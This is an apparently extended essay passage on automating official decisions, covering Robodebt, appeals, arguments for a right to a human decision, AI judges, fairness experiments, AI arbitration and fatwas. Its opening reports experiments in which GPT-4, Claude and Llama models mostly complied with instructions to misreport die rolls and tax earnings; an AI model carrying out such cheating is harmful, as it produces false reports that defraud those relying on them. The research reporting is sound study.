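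A third study used written instructions, like those people now give to language models. The 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, but about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though this lost them money.

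The fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

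Warnings reduced the machines' compliance, but a general reminder about honesty and fairness often had little effect. The most effective warning came at the end of the user's instructions and forbade the specific act: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls.

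Both tasks end in a report that someone else accepts and bases payment on, so they are reasonable stand-ins for self-certification, such as a factory certifying its own emissions. A manager who tells a system to "maximise the pass rate" may get false certificates without asking for them. He helped cause them, but he can tell an investigator that he never told anybody to lie. Explicit rules make that defence harder and leave a record.

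A clerk in an old-fashioned office could also refuse a manager's order to falsify a certificate, and if the experiments are a guide, many would. An institution that replaces the clerk with software loses this safeguard unless it builds an equivalent one, and the results suggest that it would need a specific prohibition for each kind of false report.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, ran from 2015 to 2019. It did not use a learning system, and officials could predict exactly what the calculation would produce, so Matthias's argument does not apply. It was still very hard to find anyone to answer for the results.

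Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The scheme took income that tax records reported for a year or other long period and spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly claims benefits, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other thirteen fortnights, or $26,000 in total. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income appears to be $1,000 even in the fortnights when she earned nothing, so she appears to have received benefits she was not entitled to.

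According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Robodebt scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. People who wanted to disprove a debt might need payslips from years before.

The department could recover a debt only if the person owed it, and average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the material before the decision-maker could not have shown that she owed the debt. A deeming provision could not have fixed this, because it does not supply missing evidence of income.

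Officials had known about the problem for years. Information Age reports that the Department of Social Services (DSS) received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law.

Mortgage Business reports that the government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, as they usually do when a public authority pays.

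The royal commission, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Canberra Daily's *Revealed* describes a chapter that stayed sealed until the investigations it recommended had ended. Holmes had referred people to several bodies, including the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

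The NACC (2026) announced in March that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of a response to the Ombudsman and gave a misleading account of why DSS no longer objected.

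Both findings were about misleading people who were supposed to approve or check the scheme, which kept them from correcting it, and not about sending out false debts. The NACC also found too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence against either official, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*.

The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. It attributed his failure to see that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed this and said that ministers must be able to rely on what their departments tell them. That is a reasonable defence against an allegation of corruption, but a minister who takes a scheme to Cabinet still owes the public an explanation of it, even if he was deceived and has been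 cleared of corruption.

For several years, recipients had to disprove a calculation that officials had reason to know was unsound. Nobody in this case fits Elish's description of a junior operator who takes the blame.

### The errors that nobody appeals

Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because individual challenges left the method in place. An example with invented figures shows why appeals are a weak way to correct an automated system. Suppose an authority's system issues 200,000 certificates a year and 1% are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of the people affected by an error appeal, and all succeed.

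- Wrong certificates: 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000
- Corrected on appeal: 2,000 × 0.05 = 100
- Still standing: 2,000 − 100 = 1,900

Doubling the appeal rate to 10% would still leave 1,800 errors, while halving the error rate and keeping the appeal rate at 5% would leave 950. The authority therefore gains much more from finding the cause of the errors than from improving the appeal form, though people who appeal need both.

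Some errors are unlikely to prompt an appeal. Someone wrongly refused a certificate has a reason to complain, but the owner of a dangerous lift that wrongly passed does not, and his passengers do not know that anything is wrong.

Someone other than the people affected therefore has to check the certificates. If an auditor checked a random 2,000 of the 200,000, she would expect to find about 20 errors, though the number would usually vary by chance between 11 and 29. The audit would correct few certificates directly, but the authority could use it to estimate how many were wrong. It could also reveal a shared cause. Unlike a tired inspector, whose mistakes are scattered, a program tends to repeat the same mistake in every similar case, so staff who understand one error can often search for the rest.

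The auditor's findings help only if somebody is allowed to act on them. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that a team producing interpretations with AI has to make clear who explains the overall reasons, who has the authority to revise or withdraw the result, and how a counterexample can change it. If an institution collects feedback that cannot affect the conclusion, its responsiveness is "merely a form". For certificates, this means someone needs the power to reopen cases in which nobody has appealed.

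The Australian government eventually corrected the Robodebt debts in this way. According to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. The decision covered people who had never complained, and came more than five years before the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided which officials had behaved corruptly.

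## Which declarations should be reserved for people?

Australia's parliament could have made Robodebt lawful by changing the rules on evidence of income, but it would still have been a bad scheme. Legislatures can give legal effect to a very wide range of outputs, so they have to decide which official acts machines ought not to perform. Those who would reserve some acts for humans argue that certain cases call for mercy, that officials should answer to the people they have power over, that some acts express a community's attitude, and that large-scale delegation is hard to undo.

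In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examined several such arguments and concluded that none of them justifies a general right to have a person decide. He focused mainly on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare claims and bail, and most trials don't fit that description.

### Mercy and the single case

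Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, but nobody discovered the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

Taylor needed somebody to correct her record, which a person could do after the machine had decided. Mercy, by contrast, matters even when the record is accurate. Suppose a tenant misses a deadline because her child is in hospital. An official with discretion can excuse her, and German law does not let fully automated systems make such choices. An older program could excuse her only if its designers had anticipated her reason. A language model can respond to a reason that nobody listed, so the argument for reserving these decisions for people is weaker than it was when Huq wrote.

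Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one and to have somebody consider the request. It is harder to say whether a model that reads the request has given it the kind of consideration she wants, or whether she wants a person to be moved by it.

Critics also complain that machines judge people by the group they resemble. Huq replies that a machine can use evidence about the individual and that human officials often rely on generalisations. But he distinguishes predicting what someone will do from finding that she did something. His example is a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend walks past and sees a blue screen, while the owner, who is out, believes it is blue because it usually is. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but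 there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight.

Unlike the owner's belief, the friend's depends on what was on the screen. If courts punished people on the owner's kind of evidence, good behaviour would give less protection against punishment, so the law would deter less. This is a sound reason not to convict anyone on statistics alone, whether the judge is a person or an AI system.

### Who owes the answer

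People who lose a case often want to present their side and hear why they lost. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it lets those affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron adds that such procedures treat people as having their own view about how the law applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses both views as challenges to AI judges.

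Huq doubts that human officials offer much of this in practice. In a crowded court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, and some people would find a machine less humiliating. Officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Huq adds that a machine's decisions have human reasons behind them, because designers chose its goals and training data.

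Those reasons can explain why a system gives weight to a missed payment, but they don't address a tenant's objection that her bank made the mistake. The institution needs someone who can hear that objection and change the result. This person need not have made the first decision, and having one available would also help close the responsibility gaps that worry philosophers. The argument therefore supports a right to a human answer more strongly than a ban on machine decisions.

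The time that person has also matters. Nevada planned to use AI in rulings on unemployment benefits and to cut the work on each from three hours to five minutes. As AUSPUBLAW describes the plan, the system would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee would sign its recommendation or revise it. The department would investigate whenever the referee disagreed. These investigations could reveal faults in the system, but if the department investigates only disagreements, a busy referee has a reason to agree.

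Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should look for other ways to foster human agency.

### Condemning and forgiving

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishments, unlike mere penalties such as parking tickets, express condemnation. A machine could impose the same five-year prison sentence as a judge, but it is less clear that anyone would have condemned the offender.

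If no person has considered what an offender did, it is hard to say that the community has condemned him for it. A defender of automation can reply that communities often express attitudes through things or people that don't have them. A flag at half-mast expresses mourning, and a bored judge can pass a sentence that expresses public outrage. An automated sentence might likewise express what the legislature thinks of robbery, but that is an attitude to robbery in general rather than to what this offender did.

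The argument therefore gives a good reason to reserve criminal convictions and serious sentences for people, but not parking fines, let alone pensions. Forgiveness, too, only sometimes has to be declared by a person. A victim cannot delegate forgiveness to a program, because the forgiveness would not be hers. But if a legislature pardons everyone convicted of an offence it has since abolished, a computer could issue the letters, because the legislature has already forgiven them.

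### Delegation on a large scale

An office that automates its decisions may stop hiring people who know how to make them. Other agencies connect their systems to its output, and legislators begin to write rules that suit the software. After ten years, returning to human decisions could be very expensive, even if everybody wanted to. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with an Estonian project to have AI decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge.

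Automation also makes power easier to use, so a government may use it more often. Huq's example is armed drones. If keeping a person in the decision led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, that might justify requiring one. In a benefits office, however, requiring a person mostly makes families wait longer for their money.

Some delegations have been easy to reverse. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes very well, after residents objected to it. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer bad pipes. Flint could return to human judgment because it still had people to make the choice. An institution can preserve that option by leaving a share of cases to its staff and by letting the machine's authority lapse unless someone renews it. The danger of lock-in is therefore a reason to limit how much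 is delegated and for how long, whatever the kind of act.

### The case for AI judges

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, makes the boldest proposal on the other side. He would evaluate an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produced them. His test is a competition named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

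For judges, the panel would decide whose opinions were most persuasive. Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness because experts often disagree about the correct answer. He also describes how a program might choose a result. For each possible result *r*, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, M(*r*), and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, P(M(*r*)). It then adopts the result with the highest score:

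*r\** = arg max P(M(*r*))

Volokh would begin with programs that only draft opinions. If human judges almost never needed to change the drafts, the program could be promoted, as law firms promote associates to partner. He would test fact-finding separately, using recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth. He accepts that the United States would need to amend its constitution to have AI judges in its ordinary federal courts.

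In 2019, Volokh thought a program capable of complex legal argument might never exist. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) takes it as fact that AI can read the briefs in an appeal and competently draft an opinion.

Judging opinions by their persuasiveness becomes more troubling as programs write better. If a program can write an excellent opinion for either side, a small difference in the scores may reflect its skill more than the merits of the case. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and that if an opinion persuades them, they have accepted its reasoning. But they gained that experience with human advocates, and a program trained on the panel's reactions could find weaknesses that no lawyer had found. It would be safer to have a rival system criticize each opinion before the panel voted.

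Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they perfectly predict what a good judge would decide, because the predictions would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh answers that human judges often cannot tell why they reached a conclusion either, and that the panel can be asked to look for compassion if people want compassionate judgments. This is a good answer for someone who cares only about the result, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know why she lost, because Volokh allows the AI's stated reasons to differ from whatever produced its decision.

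Human decision-makers have serious faults. Volokh mentions judges who favour good-looking litigants, lawyers who are their friends, or donors to their election campaigns. Testers can give a program the same case twice and change only the defendant's race, which they cannot reliably do with a human judge. Delay and cost also keep poorer people out of court. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that using a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%, although other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn that human flaws do not show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

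Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a more general defence. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you will act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working out what to do yourself. A landlord already has reason to keep her tenants safe. If an AI system is better than she is at identifying unsafe lifts, she will keep them safer by following its instructions to close a lift than by relying on her own judgment.

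This condition doesn't require the system to be human, but Raz limited his theory. He thought that on some questions, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. He also thought that a binding directive must at least be presented as somebody's view of what people ought to do. If an AI system has no views, its directives would have to be presented as the inspectorate's views. A landlord who is a lift engineer may also have less reason to defer than her neighbour, though the law will bind them both.

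*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. The model can also advise people on what the law requires before they act, which would help them follow their reasons much as Raz had in mind. Paar (2026) thinks accommodating AI judges would mean radically rethinking the judiciary's role in a democracy, and thus law itself. The two views are compatible, because Kieffaber's imaginary country starts with a very different judiciary.

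### How people rate human and AI judges

Research suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so public reactions matter even to someone who cares only about results. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested these reactions in two experiments with American participants. Each participant read a story in which a man received an unfavorable decision. In the first experiment, he was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

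The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story and had a larger sample.

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment (1,710 people) | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment (5,086 people) |
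|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The gap is modest, at about half a point. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, with no clear difference in the size of the increase, although in the algorithm's hearing John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that gave a hearing and an understandable decision about as highly as a human who gave neither, but they rated a human who gave both more highly.

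The gap was also not clearly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera. If people thought only a human could properly condemn someone, the gap would probably be larger for the manslaughter sentence, though the first experiment may have been too small to detect this.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what explained the gap in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. Participants seem to have doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described both judges as highly accurate. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, the gap could shrink as people see evidence that the systems work.

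*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, that added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. The judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding the judge closed the fairness gap even when the review was minimal, completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

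The researchers call this danger "human-washing", where token oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate. An institution could win public approval with reviews as empty as those at Cigna. These ratings can show whether people will accept a procedure but are a poor guide to whether the reviewer does anything.

People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots*, an online experiment published in 2024, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money, yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when humans made them. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, by Henning and Langenbach, finds that public decisions seem fairer when reasons are given, and an automated office could give reasons at little cost.

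### Arbitrators and muftis

Arbitration is a natural place to try an AI judge because the parties can agree to use one. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

The name "AI Arbitrator" overstates the system's role. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. Checking the summary is a useful safeguard because the parties can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result.

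An arbitration award may also need a human's signature to have legal force. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a scholar, Schmitz, who questions whether American courts could enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human had signed off on it.

In an October fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised that its AI arbitration service cuts costs by at least 35% and time by 20–25%. But the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The figures must therefore have come from tests or estimates, and they do not show how much time a human arbitrator will spend on a real draft.

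Some religious authorities are stricter. A fatwa is an opinion on Islamic law from a qualified scholar, called a mufti, and it usually does not bind the person who asked for it. Jordan's General Iftaa Department rules in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* that AI is not a mufti and that nobody can attribute a fatwa to it. A mufti may use AI under his direct supervision, but he may not delegate issuing fatwas to it, and he bears the whole religious responsibility. The department worries that software will overlook the questioner's circumstances and that people will mistake a technical answer for a fatwa.

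Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, similarly ruled in January 2026 that Muslims may not rely entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

Other authorities have been more willing to experiment. Dubai set up a "Virtual Ifta" programme in 2019 but ended it within two years as the government turned to business uses of AI, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*. In Iran, the Qom seminary works with an AI research centre, though religious leaders there describe AI as just another tool.

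Under the Jordanian position, a chatbot's answer is not a fatwa even if it correctly reports the scholars' usual view, because a fatwa comes from someone who takes religious responsibility for it. The arbitration service also keeps a human issuer, but partly for a reason that a legislature could remove by amending a statute.

### Automating only favourable decisions

The policy in Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* lets a computer decide a benefit claim alone only if the decision favours the claimant. When a parent applies for the Scottish Child Payment, the computer makes the award if the family meets the criteria and otherwise passes the application to a case worker. Families who already receive that payment can get certain grants without applying, unless they have opted out.

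This meets several objections to automation. A parent who gets the money on time has not been condemned, does not need mercy, and seldom wants an explanation. The agency also keeps staff who can decide claims. But they may end up deciding only the claims that the computer did not approve, which could lead them to expect a refusal before they open the file. The agency could test for this by mixing in some claims that the computer would have approved.

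A favourable decision can also be wrong. Scotland is taking over some disability benefits from the UK government, and its computer makes the new award automatically if the records match. If the old award was too low, the new one could be too low as well, and no case worker would have looked at it. Claimants therefore need an easy way to challenge awards as well as refusals. An approval can also harm the recipient, as a wrongly renewed prescription might.

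The larger difficulty is that a decision that favours the applicant can harm someone else. A child payment made by mistake costs the public a little money, but a mistaken lift certificate endangers passengers. Granting bail favours the defendant and may frighten the person he is accused of attacking. When a city has one vacant flat and two families who need it, approving one application means refusing the other, so a rule that automates only approvals would in effect automate a refusal too.

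Reversing the Scottish rule would be safer for lifts. The system could take a lift out of service as soon as its sensor readings looked wrong, and a human inspector would have to approve its return. The owner would sometimes lose a day's use of a safe lift, so he should be able to get an inspector quickly. Bail has no equally safe default, because a wrong refusal keeps someone in jail before trial and a wrong release may put another person in danger. A person should therefore consider both sides before either decision takes effect.
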